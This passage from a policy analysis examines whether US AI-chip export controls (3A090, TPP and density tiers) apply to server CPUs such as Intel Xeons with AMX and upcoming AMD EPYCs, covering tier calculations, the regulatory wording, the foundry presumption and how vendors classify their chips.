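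The 8480+ and 8592+ are outside both tiers at the base clock and in the lower tier at the all-core turbo. The Max 9480 has as many cores as the 8480+ but a slower turbo, so its TPP at that turbo is 0.6% below the 2,400 threshold. This is odd for a rule about AI chips, because HBM should make the Max 9480 better than the 8480+ at generating text with a language model, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

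The H200 has more than twice the TPP of the 6980P running at its all-core turbo. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, but this is the sparse rate, and only half of it counts toward TPP. The H200's performance density is about ten times that of the 8592+.

CSET lists the H20 among the reduced-performance accelerators that Nvidia made after the export controls. Its dense 8-bit rate of 296 TOPS gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is also too low for either tier. The US government imposed a separate licence requirement on it in 2025. At its all-core turbo, the 8592+ has a TPP 28% higher than the H20's, and the 6980P has one 77% higher even at its base clock. But the H20 can read about 4,000 GB per second from memory, nearly five times as much as the 6980P, so it would generate text from a large model much faster.

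The CPUs without matrix engines are all outside both tiers. Most have a TPP below 1,600, which is too low for any of the tests to apply. The EPYC 9996 could exceed 1,600, but it would then also need a density of at least 3.2 to fall into a tier. Even the 8592+, which has AMX, reaches only about 2.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the all-core turbo, with only the AMX units counted, and changes a single assumption in each row.

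| Change | 8480+ | Max 9480 | 8592+ | 6980P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Lower | None | Lower | Stricter |
| Base clock | None | None | None | Probably lower |
| Maximum turbo on every core | Lower | Lower | Lower | Stricter |
| AMX speed limit 15% below the all-core turbo | None | None | Lower | Stricter |
| One or both vector units added | Lower | Lower | Lower | Stricter |
| Die area 20% larger | None | None | Lower | Stricter |

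**Clock speed** has the largest effect. Choosing the base clock changes the result for three of the four chips. One processor can also have two base clocks. Kechichian's slides list the 6990E+ with a base clock of 2.2 GHz and an all-core turbo of 2.8 GHz at 450 watts, but 1.7 and 2.4 GHz at 330 watts. This doesn't affect the class of the 6990E+, which has no matrix engine. If Intel offered the same choice on a chip with AMX, an exporter using the base clock would have to decide which power setting to classify. The rule specifies the theoretical maximum, which favours the higher power setting.

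The 15% reduction for the AMX speed limit is only an illustration. The 8480+ falls out of the lower tier if its AMX limit is 8% to 12% below its all-core turbo, depending on which area estimate is right. The 8592+ and the 6980P stay in the tier until the gap reaches about 20% and 28%, respectively. A gap of about 10% would not be surprising, so the 8480+'s place in the lower tier is uncertain even if the calculation doesn't use the base clock.

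The Max 9480 is the only one of the four that changes tier when the exporter counts its vector units as processing units. Counting one vector unit per core raises its TPP from 2,386 to 2,535. Its density is then between 1.61 and 1.68, barely enough for the lower tier.

**Die area.** The 8480+ would leave the lower tier if its applicable area exceeded 1,720 mm², which is 9% more than the larger estimate. Mistakenly measuring the bigger pre-production version of its dies would not give an area that large.

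If Intel doubled the AMX rate in Xeon 6, even the 6960P would be in the stricter tier at its base clock. Intel seems unlikely to have lowered the rate, since it promotes AMX as a reason to run AI on these processors.

Under all of these changes, the three older Xeons stay out of the stricter tier, and the EPYC 9965, the 6990E+ and Graviton3 stay out of both tiers. Even if every core of the 8592+ ran at its maximum turbo of 3.9 GHz and both vector units were counted, its TPP would be 4,600. Doubling the assumed rate of the 6990E+ would raise its TPP to 1,652 at the all-core turbo, but it would enter a tier only if its 17 logic dies fit into 516 mm², or about 30 mm² each.

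If the exporter uses the base clock, the 6980P is no longer in the stricter tier. To leave the lower tier too, it would need both the base clock and dies totaling more than 2,621 mm², and its dies are probably smaller than that.

### CSET's survey of AI chips

In August 2024, CSET published the broadest check of CPUs against the thresholds. Its researchers analysed more than 900 AI chip products, including GPUs, CPUs, other accelerators and some complete circuit boards. They looked up or calculated each product's TPP and density and judged whether the company designed or marketed it for data centres.

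| CPUs that appeared to exceed the thresholds | Number | What CSET thought an export to China might need |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon data-centre models | 13 | Notice under NAC |
| Tachyum Prodigy models | 3 | A full licence |
| Tesla D1 | 1 | A full licence |

The Xeon result agrees with the calculations above. At the all-core turbo, the fourth and fifth generations reach the lower tier but not the stricter one. A count of only 13 qualifying models is also plausible, since a Xeon at 3.0 GHz needs 49 cores to reach a TPP of 2,400, which excludes most of Intel's range.

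CSET's formula uses one rate for each core and, where a processor supports several extensions, the number format that maximises TPP. It does not appear to add the throughput of the vector units to that of AMX. The Max 9480 would fall just below 2,400 by this method, so counting both could make the list slightly longer.

The four chips in the full-licence group were more unusual. Tachyum, a small chip company, put a large matrix processor in each core of Prodigy. The chips were not available to buy at the time, and Tachyum had still not released Prodigy by late 2025, when it announced a redesign for a 2-nanometre process. Tesla built the D1 for its own Dojo supercomputer, not for sale as a server CPU. Its advertised 362 TFLOPS in BF16 gives a TPP of 5,792. The D1 is closer to an AI accelerator with many small programmable cores than to a Xeon, and some analysts would not call it a CPU.

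In August 2024, no server CPU that an ordinary customer could order was in the stricter tier. Intel launched the 6980P the following month. By CSET's method, it was probably the first mainstream server processor to reach that tier, so the survey's count of 13 lower-tier Xeons no longer represents Intel's range well.

CSET warned that its table was not a compliance tool. It could not find the die area of some chips, so their density is unknown. This matters most for CPUs with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, which include the older Xeons. CSET focused its checks on products with a TPP of at least 1,600, so it is less likely to have missed a chip far above the thresholds than to have misclassified a chip near them. It expected the share of CPUs above the thresholds to grow as vendors improved their matrix hardware.

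### Intel's Diamond Rapids

The next Xeon with performance cores, Diamond Rapids, will go much further past 4,800. Kechichian promised "50% more cores" in the earlier slides, which would mean 192 if Intel was comparing it with the 128-core 6980P. *Diamond Rapids*, a later and more detailed presentation by Sistla, Intel's chief architect for Xeon performance, describes a chip with up to 256 cores, AMX and support for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

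Intel has not announced clock speeds, but they would have to be extremely low to keep the largest model out of the stricter tier:

| Cores | TPP per GHz at the current AMX rate | TPP reaches 4,800 at | TPP at 1.6 GHz | TPP at 2.0 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 3,146 | 1.53 GHz | 5,033 | 6,291 |
| 256 | 4,194 | 1.14 GHz | 6,711 | 8,389 |

The lowest base clock in Intel's current Xeon 6+ range is 1.6 GHz, for a 264-core model limited to 300 watts. At that speed, Diamond Rapids would be in the stricter tier with either core count. The top Diamond Rapids model would therefore probably be in the same class at base or turbo clock, whereas the class of most current Xeons depends on which clock is used.

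Adding FP8 would not change the TPP if AMX processed it at the same speed as INT8, because both formats have the same bit length. If Intel also doubled the matrix rate, 256 cores would reach a TPP of 4,800 at 0.57 GHz. The faster rate could also matter under the January 2026 licensing policy, which offers case-by-case review only to chips with a TPP below 21,000. At the current AMX rate, a 256-core chip would stay under that limit up to 5 GHz. At double the rate, it would exceed the limit above 2.5 GHz, and applications for China would face a presumption of denial. Memory bandwidth would not prevent case-by-case review, since Sistla gives a maximum of 1.6 TB per second, about a quarter of the policy's limit.

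Die area would matter only for reduced versions. Diamond Rapids has 16 core dies stacked on four base dies, plus two dies for memory and I/O. Rißka reports in *Intel Diamond Rapids* that Intel makes the core dies on its 18A-P process and the base dies on Intel 3-T. Both processes are non-planar, so both kinds of die count toward the area. If the 22 dies averaged more than 136 mm², their total would exceed 3,000 mm², and the lower tier would no longer apply at any TPP.

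Intel could then sell a version with a TPP just below 4,800 that was outside both tiers. At 2.0 GHz this would mean disabling 110 of the 256 cores. Disabling AMX would be simpler and would keep every core, though the buyer would lose the matrix hardware. Intel has a strong reason to consider such versions, because China provided 27% of its revenue in 2023, according to CSET. (That figure covers the whole company, not just Xeons.)

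Diamond Rapids is not on sale yet, but Intel plans to launch it in 2027. Roach (2026) reported in November, in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, that two partners had displayed the chip at a supercomputing conference, one of them in a running server.

### AMD's 256-core EPYC and its successor

AMD's newest server family, code-named Venice, has as many cores as Diamond Rapids but no matrix engine. AMD lists the largest model, the EPYC 9996, with a base clock of 2.55 GHz and a maximum boost of 4.1 GHz. If each core has the same number and width of vector units as a core in the EPYC 9965, the chip's TPP is 1,337 at the base clock and reaches the lowest threshold, 1,600, at 3.05 GHz. It may well be able to run all its cores at that speed, which would make it the first EPYC to pass that threshold.

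Its die area would still almost certainly keep it out of 3A090. xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) describes eight compute dies and two I/O dies. Even with every core at maximum boost, the ten dies would have to average no more than 67 mm² for the chip to enter the lower tier. Each compute die contains 32 cores and 128 MB of cache. If that cache took up as much area per megabyte as the cache Intel added to Emerald Rapids, it alone would occupy about 58 mm². AMD's newer process should shrink the cache, but the cores also take up area.

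The result depends on the assumed number of vector pipes. If each core could perform twice as many MACs per cycle as in the previous generation, the EPYC 9996 would have a TPP of 2,674 at its base clock. An area of up to 1,671 mm², which is plausible for a processor like this, would then put it in the lower tier.

New number formats alone would not have this effect, since a vector unit normally has the same TPP in every format. HotHardware's *AMD Confirms Zen 6 CPUs Will Support AVX512* lists new instructions for 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer arithmetic, and AMD's *ZenDNN 6.0* (2026) confirms FP16 support. HotHardware also lists AVX512_BMM, whose instructions multiply matrices of single bits. These use logical operations instead of ordinary addition, so they probably don't fit the rule's definition of a MAC, but BIS has not addressed the point. If they did count, Venice could have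 a much higher TPP.

A planned version called the 9006X will stack extra cache dies with the compute dies. xpu.pub expects the largest configuration to have 96 cores. Even if all of them ran at 5 GHz, its TPP would be only 983, so it wouldn't matter whether the cache dies count toward the area.

In September 2026, TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* reported that AMD expected systems with the larger Venice processors, including the 9996, in the fourth quarter. On 10 November, *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled* (Chiappetta, 2026) still listed pricing as undecided. The 9006X is due in the second half of 2027.

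AMD's position will probably change in 2028. According to xpu.pub, the next core design, Zen 7, will introduce ACE, the matrix extension that AMD and Intel developed together. AMD (2026) describes ACE support as a future feature in its white paper on Venice. Wccftech reports that one ACE operation does 16 times as much arithmetic as the equivalent vector instruction. For 512-bit vectors, that is 16,384 operations × bit length, so a core that started one ACE operation per cycle would match the current AMX rate.

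For a chip with 256 such cores at 2.55 GHz, the result depends on how often each core can start one:

| ACE operations started per core | TPP | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| One per cycle | 10,695 | Stricter |
| One every two cycles | 5,348 | Stricter |
| One every four cycles | 2,674 | Lower if area is at most 1,671 mm² |

Today's EPYCs stay out of 3A090 because their performance density is low. XPU.pub expects ACE to add little to a CPU's complexity and area. If so, density would rise almost as fast as TPP, and AMD would have much less margin below the threshold.

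## Whether the rules cover CPUs, and what regulators have said

The tier results so far assume that 3A090 applies to CPUs. Its wording probably covers them, although BIS probably wasn't thinking of CPUs when it wrote the entry. As of 6 December 2026, BIS does not appear to have settled the question publicly. For foundries that make chips for other companies, a 2025 rule makes the question largely irrelevant, and it is much harsher on Chinese CPU designers than on Intel or AMD.

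### The wording that favours coverage

Both tiers of 3A090 apply to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) printed that text in February 2025, and neither its summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's lists a change to it. The phrase doesn't distinguish between kinds of processor, and a CPU is a digital processing unit in any ordinary sense. In the background to its January 2025 rule for foundries, BIS also defined the controlled chips purely by performance, as "ICs exceeding specified performance thresholds".

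Under Note 3 to the entry, the circuits covered "include" GPUs, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, vision processors, text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, field-programmable logic devices and application-specific integrated circuits. CPUs are not on the list, but "include" normally introduces examples, so a chip can be missing from the list and still fall under the entry.

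BIS uses different words when it wants to narrow a control. The January 2025 rule also has a note to 3B994, an entry for chipmaking equipment, under which the covered items "are limited to" equipment designed for volume production. In 3A090 itself, the HBM paragraph exempts packages that combine HBM with logic if their "dominant function" is processing. BIS could have used a similar test to exempt processors whose main function is not AI, but it did not.

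The word "include" does not always mean that a list is open-ended, though. In Note 1 to the same entry, BIS wrote that authorised chip designers "include" all designers that meet certain conditions. There, "include" must mean only those designers, since the conditions would otherwise have no effect.

The note's list includes accelerators, and Intel markets the AMX unit in its Xeons as a built-in accelerator. But the note lists kinds of integrated circuit, and an AMX unit is part of a core rather than a separate chip, which weakens the argument that the note covers Xeons. The overlap still makes it harder to argue that Xeons have nothing in common with the listed products.

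The only clear exemption, in Note 2, does not cover server CPUs. A chip is exempt from both tiers if its vendor neither designs nor markets it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. Intel sells Xeons for data centres, so they fail the first condition whatever their TPP. The 6980P also fails the second at its all-core turbo. If Intel sold similar silicon as a workstation processor, a chip with the 8592+'s TPP of about 3,041 would be exempt, provided BIS accepted that Intel had not designed it for data centres.

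The purpose of the controls also suggests that they cover CPUs. BIS says it wants to limit China's access to the processing power needed for advanced AI models, supercomputers and weapons design. Each CPU in China's LineShine supercomputer, which has no GPUs, has a TPP of about 7,720. A rule that exempted such chips because they are CPUs would miss much of what BIS is trying to control.

### CPUs are missing from the list

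The best evidence that BIS did not intend 3A090 to cover CPUs is that a neighbouring entry, 3A991.p, specifically mentions them, according to CSET. 3A991.p is an anti-terrorism control on a much wider range of less powerful chips, and BIS updated it at the same time as 3A090. The drafters therefore had CPUs in mind but did not name them in 3A090. Lawyers often treat a difference like this as deliberate.

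BIS may not have mentioned CPUs in 3A090 simply because it had little reason to. When it first wrote the entry in October 2022, no mainstream CPU was near a TPP of 4,800. Many CPUs were powerful enough for the anti-terrorism entry, so exporters needed to know that that entry covered CPUs. CSET suggests that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the 3A090 threshold for a number of years. If BIS simply failed to foresee that they would reach it, the omission is weak evidence of how 3A090 applies to a CPU that does.

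That explanation is less convincing for the 2023 version. BIS added the lower tier that year, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for large chips, but still did not add CPUs to the list. Intel had been selling the Xeon 8480+, which falls in the lower tier at its all-core turbo, since January. BIS may have assumed that the entry did not cover CPUs, or nobody there may have run the formula on a Xeon. The second seems at least as likely, because CPU data sheets rarely include the figure needed to calculate TPP.

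The list of chips is too broad to give much support to another argument for an exemption, which is that an open list covers only things of the same kind as its examples. Most of the listed chips are specialised hardware, whereas a CPU is general-purpose. But the list includes field-programmable logic devices, which the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, and application-specific circuits, which can be almost anything that a company designs for one use. Both can contain ordinary processor cores. It is hard to name a feature that all the listed chips share and a CPU with 128 matrix engines lacks.

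### The reference to exclusion "under Note 2 or 3"

Note 4 supports a more technical argument for an exemption. The .z classes, including 5A992.z, apply to products that meet the 3A090 parameters. Under Note 4, they do not apply to a chip that is excluded from 3A090 "under Note 2 or 3".

Without Note 4, an official could argue that a CPU outside 3A090 still belongs in 5A992.z because it has the required TPP. Note 4 rules this out for any chip that the earlier notes exclude, so a vendor that wins the argument about 3A090 doesn't have to repeat it for 5A992.z.

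But the note also implies that Note 3 can exclude chips. Note 3 contains only the list and a pointer to further examples of integrated circuits, so it could exclude chips only if the list were complete. CPUs would then be outside both 3A090 and 5A992.z. A lawyer for a CPU vendor would add that every word in a regulation should have some effect, and "or 3" has none if the list is only a set of examples.

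The other possibility is that BIS made a numbering mistake. It has changed the entry several times, and in April 2024, BIS (2024) corrected what it called "inadvertent errors" in its 2023 rules. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added controls on HBM that December, which are now in paragraph 3A090.c. Note 4 refers to that paragraph, so at least part of the note dates from then or later. In January 2025, BIS inserted the foundry presumption as a new Note 1, which required renumbering the other notes and correcting every reference to them.

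The text of Note 4 before those changes is the best evidence of which explanation is right. If it referred only to the data-centre exemption, "or 3" probably results from the renumbering. If it also referred to the product list, the case for a deliberate exclusion is much stronger.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule contains enough similar mistakes to make an error plausible:

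| Subject | What BIS printed | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a die's transistor count | Three different labels for the same note | The references do not match |
| List of approved chip designers | "supplement no. 6 to this part" | The list is in a different part of the regulations |
| Chips that a foundry must presume are controlled | Those "below 30 billion transistors" | BIS's own explanation has "exceeding" |
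| Higher transistor limits for later years | Limits for 2027 and for 2029 onward | There is no new limit for 2028 |

The third mistake reverses the meaning of the sentence. BIS reprinted the whole entry a month later, but only to correct its table of licence requirements. It left both this sentence and Note 4 unchanged, which does not show that BIS had considered "or 3" and wanted to keep it.

BIS's explanation of its January 2025 changes to 3A090 covers only the foundry presumption and the transistor count. It would be strange for BIS to exempt the main processor in nearly every server through a brief cross-reference in a note about other classes, without explaining why. Still, Note 4 makes it hard to argue that the rule clearly covers CPUs.

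### How strong the case for coverage is

CSET concluded in August 2024 that BIS probably had not meant to control CPUs, but that a CPU above the thresholds needed authorisation "as the regulation is currently written". The wording matters more to an exporter than the intent, because a regulator's failure to anticipate a product is not normally a defence if the regulation's wording covers it.

CSET's reading is informed, but it isn't a legal ruling. It comes from two research analysts and a software engineer, and both analysts also consulted for the law firm Covington & Burling on semiconductor policy. It relies on the list in 3A090 and the contrast with 3A991.p, and does not discuss Note 4. It also predates BIS's publication of the January 2025 text.

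On balance, the reading that covers CPUs is stronger. It follows the main text of the entry, gives "include" its usual meaning and fits the purpose of the controls. The opposing reading depends on the list being complete, which is supported mostly by an omission and a cross-reference that may be a mistake. Still, a vendor has a serious argument for treating its CPUs as outside 3A090.

BIS would find it harder to punish that vendor than to disagree with it, because the agency would have to explain why it had never told CPU makers that the entry applied to them, even after researchers publicly asked. BIS would have a much stronger case if it first published its interpretation and then enforced it against later shipments.

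### What BIS has published since August 2024

The trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported CSET's request for clarification in *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say*. BIS has since issued several rules and statements on advanced chips, but the main ones either cover CPUs without mentioning them or use accelerators as their examples.

| Date | What BIS did | Closest it came to the CPU question |
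|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Created the foundry presumption | Applied it to all advanced logic chips, with no exception for CPUs |
| February 2025 | Corrected and reprinted 3A090 | Left the product list and Note 4 unchanged |
| January 2026 | Eased licence reviews for some chips | Gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that controls follow Chinese-owned companies abroad | Coverage focused on Nvidia and AMD accelerators |
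| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to controlled chips | Referred to chips and servers for "super intelligence" |

The May statement concerned buyers outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), it required licences to sell them chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X. Officials disputed whether there had been a gap to close, but the dispute was about which buyers the rules covered, not which chips.

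In its press release on the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) described the rule's subject as "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". BIS explains in the rule that "SI" now replaces "AI" under an executive order. This language suggests that BIS still has accelerators in mind, but the rule's legal scope depends on how a product is classified. If a Xeon belongs in 5A992.z, the remote-access rule applies to it, even though it would not normally be called a super intelligence chip.

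Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule uses the term "AI commodities" and was clearly written with accelerators in mind, but its conditions for case-by-case review don't restrict that review to GPUs. A covered Xeon could therefore qualify, but the laboratory testing it would face the same unresolved choice between the base clock and the all-core turbo.

BIS's summary of that rule adds a condition that could exclude future CPUs. It describes the eligible chips as those already commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. If BIS applies the condition strictly, an application to export Intel's Diamond Rapids (due in 2027) to China would face a presumption of denial even if the chip's TPP is well below the 21,000 limit.

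BIS may have given Intel or another vendor a private answer, since a company that is unsure can apply for a classification or ask for an advisory opinion. That would explain why vendors have not pressed for a public answer. It is equally possible that nobody has asked, because an unfavourable answer would hurt a vendor more than the uncertainty does.

Vendors can now easily raise the issue by commenting on the November 2026 rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. A question about which CPUs belong in the .z classes would be relevant because the rule adds consequences to those classes.

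### Restrictions that do not depend on the answer

BIS can restrict a particular chip without deciding whether 3A090 covers CPUs. The US government did something like this in April 2025 with Nvidia's H20, which is outside both tiers. A vendor may therefore have to stop selling a chip to China even if the chip is below the thresholds or outside 3A090 entirely.

A similar requirement might affect large CPUs, depending on what it measured. A threshold set at the H20's memory bandwidth would not cover the 6980P, which has about a fifth as much. A threshold based on connections to other chips might cover it, since the 6980P's PCI Express lanes alone can carry about 768 GB per second in both directions combined.

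Memory bandwidth would be a sensible way to separate most CPUs from accelerators, though not all, since Intel has sold a Xeon with HBM. BIS already uses memory bandwidth in its January 2026 licensing policy. For inference with large models, it would be a better guide to a chip's usefulness than whether the vendor calls the chip a CPU.

### CSET's advice to BIS

CSET described the drawbacks of exempting CPUs and of continuing to control them, but did not recommend either option. It also suggested what BIS should do if it kept the controls on CPUs.

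An exemption would give China more chips for inference and, indirectly, for training. But controls could cost US vendors revenue and push Chinese buyers toward domestic designers such as Loongson, Alibaba's T-Head and Huawei's HiSilicon. CSET thought buyers might switch even if BIS restricted only the fastest CPUs, because they might fear that it would restrict others later. Vendors could limit both effects by selling versions without matrix engines, which would still run databases, websites and other ordinary server software.

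If Intel can disable AMX cheaply, regulators could restrict matrix engines without restricting server CPUs in general, which weakens the economic case for an exemption. The concern about trust would remain, because a Chinese cloud company that receives a Xeon with AMX deliberately disabled has good reason to wonder what the next restriction will be.

If BIS wanted an exemption, it would need to define a CPU. CSET's survey classified each product by the part that performs the most AI operations per second. That works well for a package with separate CPU and GPU dies, but less well for a Xeon. AMX accounts for about 89% of a Xeon core's peak arithmetic at short bit lengths, counting AMX and both vector units, so the chip could be called either a CPU or an accelerator. A loose definition would also let a designer put large matrix engines into many small programmable cores, a design close to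 Tesla's D1, and call the chip a CPU.

CSET's three recommendations for continued controls included a standard method for calculating a CPU's TPP, which BIS has not provided. CSET also advised BIS to check whether its rules covered licences for instruction set architectures and processor cores, and to consider controlling any that were not covered. An instruction set architecture specifies which instructions a processor understands, and a core licence gives the buyer a finished processor design to build into a chip. Most CPU makers depend on Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of RISC-V designs for their instruction sets or cores, whereas AI accelerators usually have their own instruction sets.

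Otherwise, a Chinese company that could not buy a controlled CPU might license the technology to design one. The Chinese server processors with Arm's SME make this a practical concern, although they do not show which licences their designers used. Arm is British, so BIS could control its licences only where they fall under US jurisdiction.

CSET's third recommendation was to give foundries a better warning sign. Under BIS's earlier guidance, a foundry had to investigate an order if the chip would have more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. Very few CPUs have HBM, so almost none would trigger the warning. BIS addressed this gap five months later with a measure that was not specific to CPUs.

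### The foundry presumption

The January 2025 rule presumes that any logic chip a foundry exports is a 3A090.a chip for data centres if it is made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. This presumption applies to GPUs, CPUs and phone processors.

BIS wanted a test that foundries could check themselves. It had found that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the 3A090 thresholds.

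As BIS wrote the rule in 2025, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must show | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | A TPP and performance density that keep the chip out of 3A090.a | The designer cannot be Chinese-owned |
| The foundry | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries |
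| An approved packaging company | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package | The company packages the chip |

The original list of 33 approved designers included Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, but not Arm, Fujitsu or Tachyum. Designers from Taiwan and many US-allied countries could count as authorised for a limited time if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips to pass on to BIS.

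The transistor limit rises for chips without HBM, to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. This helps CPUs more than AI accelerators, since most large accelerators have HBM. But 30 or 40 billion transistors is not many for a server processor. At an illustrative density of 100 million transistors per mm², a chip with 300 mm² of advanced logic would reach 30 billion by the foundry's estimate. A processor as large as the Xeon 8592+, with roughly 1,500 mm² of silicon, would stay below 30 billion only if the density were under 20 million per mm².

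If a chip's estimated transistor count is over the limit, the foundry can use design software to count the transistors. Chips usually have fewer transistors than the process allows, so this could bring a CPU with an estimate slightly over the limit under it, but it would not do so for most large server CPUs.

The transistor count is a poor substitute for TPP when the chip is a CPU. A hypothetical 64-core processor with two 512-bit vector units per core and no matrix engine would have a TPP of about 341 at 2.6 GHz, roughly a fifth of the lowest threshold. If the chip had 400 mm² of logic at 100 million transistors per mm², the foundry would estimate 40 billion transistors and have to presume the chip was in the stricter tier. Much of that silicon might be cache, which adds transistors without raising TPP.

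### CPUs made abroad for Chinese designers

US rules can apply to a chip designed by a Chinese company and made by a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea. They cover certain foreign-made chips that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. BIS says advanced chip production requires US technology, software and tools, so few foreign foundries could avoid the rules by changing suppliers.

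A designer headquartered in China, or owned by a company there, cannot be an approved or authorised designer. Until November 2026, a foundry could still clear such a designer's chips through the transistor count. A large server CPU would usually have failed that test, but a smaller CPU could pass, whatever its TPP.

The November 2026 rule appears to close this route as well. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, reports that foundries and packaging companies can no longer use the count for designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or for those with an ultimate parent there. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to 이, the rule aims to stop Chinese-backed shell companies from dividing an AI chip into parts small enough to pass. Morrison Foerster's summary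 confirms that the affected routes depend on where the designer or its parent is located.

The effect on CPUs is therefore much broader than the TPP thresholds suggest:

| Non-planar CPU from an outside foundry | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designer, 25 billion transistors, TPP 200 | Transistor count could clear it | Presumed to be 3A090.a |
| Chinese designer, 40 billion transistors, TPP 341 | Presumed to be 3A090.a | Presumed to be 3A090.a |
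| AMD or another approved designer, 40 billion transistors, TPP 341 | Designer's data sheet clears it | Designer's data sheet clears it |

The Chinese designer's remaining option is to seek a licence. A shipment to China from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea would face a presumption of denial rather than case-by-case review. Sending the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country would also require a licence.

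The foundry cannot overcome the presumption by showing that the chip is a CPU, because the rule has no exemption for CPUs and does not list chip type among the ways to overcome the presumption. Even if Note 3 does exclude CPUs from 3A090, the foundry has no obvious way to use that argument. The presumption does not apply to a vendor that sells its own finished processor, so the vendor can decide that its chip is a CPU outside 3A090 and classify it that way.

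This contrast could cause a problem for AMD, which relies on outside foundries. Its current EPYCs are unaffected because their TPP is low enough that they can be cleared with a data sheet. But a future 256-core EPYC with a matrix engine as fast as AMX in every core would have a TPP of about 10,700 at 2.55 GHz, and AMD could not truthfully state a TPP and density that kept it out of 3A090.a. The foundry would have to treat it as a stricter-tier chip, even if AMD later sold the same processor as an ordinary CPU.

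AMD might still be able to make the processor, because Licence Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which BIS kept in the November 2026 rule, lets companies ship chips from approved designers for development and production in countries outside the arms-embargoed group. But AMD's foundry would then export the processor under the rules for advanced AI chips, and AMD would have to classify it again before selling it to a customer in China.

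## How Intel, AMD and other vendors classify their server processors

Intel lists its large Xeons under 5A992.c, the ordinary class for mass-market products with encryption, and its data-centre GPUs under 5A992.z, the class for products that also meet the AI chip parameters. It has not publicly explained why it does not list the Xeons under 5A992.z. AMD publishes export figures for its EPYC processors, but these include neither a class nor a TPP. Intel has made special versions of its accelerators for China, but no vendor appears to have made a China version of a server CPU by disabling its matrix engines.

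### Intel's product listings

Each Intel product page shows an ECCN and a field called CCATS, named after the system in which BIS tracks classification requests. The field normally holds the number of a BIS ruling. Intel lists the 128-core 6980P and the 120-core 6979P as 5A992.C, but their CCATS fields contain "740.17B1", which refers to a paragraph of the export regulations. Intel lists the older 8480+ as 5A992C with the ruling number G180729, and gives the same number for the Max 9480.

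Intel puts the 6980P, 6979P, 8480+ and Max 9480 in the same class. Under the TPP formula, however, the 6980P and 6979P are in the stricter tier at their all-core turbo, the 8480+ is in the lower tier, and the Max 9480 falls just below the lower tier.

Some listings have a longer code, such as 5A992CN3 for Intel's Max 9462, again with ruling number G180729. According to Intel's export compliance page, such endings are for internal processing. C stands for US mass-market approval, and N3 is a mass-market classification for "general-purpose commercial components". The ending concerns the encryption rules, not AI chips, so it does not show that Intel considers Xeons too general-purpose for 3A090.

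Intel lists its Data Center GPU Max 1550 and the smaller Max 1100 under a different code, 5A992ZA1. The Z almost certainly refers to 5A992.z, but Intel's table of code endings does not explain "A1". When a customer on Intel's forum asked what the code meant, support staff replied with an email address and links to general export pages.

The Xeon listings are unlikely to be simply out of date. Intel (2023) was promoting the Max GPUs in January 2023, nine months before BIS created the .z classes, so Intel must have changed the GPUs' classification later. It launched the Xeon 6980P in September 2024, almost a year after BIS created 5A992.z.

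### BIS rulings and self-classification

Licence Exception ENC, in section 740.17 of the regulations, covers exports of encryption products. Paragraph (b)(1) lets vendors classify many of these products themselves, without waiting for BIS to review them, so the entry "740.17B1" for the 6980P and 6979P suggests that Intel classified them itself. BIS extended this option to most mass-market encryption chips in 2021, which may be why Intel cites a paragraph for its newer Xeons and a ruling for its older ones.

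A ruling carries more weight because it is BIS's own answer about a product, but its value as evidence about 3A090 depends on its date. A ruling that put a Xeon in 5A992.c after October 2023 would be good evidence that BIS did not consider the chip controlled, because BIS would have had to choose between .c and .z. BIS did not have that choice before then.

G180729 is probably too old to help. The lower tier, the only one the 8480+ could fall into, dates from October 2023. Intel began selling the 8480+ that January and would normally have settled its encryption class by then. Intel also uses the number for chips with different core counts, clock speeds and memory, which suggests that the ruling concerned the encryption hardware they share. Intel was already using one ruling number for several chips in April 2018, when its *Encryption Classification Report 5A992-5D992* (2018) listed the same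 number for the Core i5-8400, i5-8500 and i7-8700.

Intel's GPU listings also suggest that the encryption ruling it cites for the 8480+ does not explain why that chip stayed in 5A992.c. Intel lists the Max 1550 GPU in 5A992.z with ruling number G157815L2. In August 2018, more than four years before BIS created 3A090, Intel's *Encryption Classification Report 5A992-5D992* (2018) cited G157815L1 for several server systems. Unless "L2" marks a later BIS decision, Intel must have moved the GPU into .z on some other basis, most likely its own calculation, despite the old encryption ruling.

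### What a 5A992.c listing means for exporters

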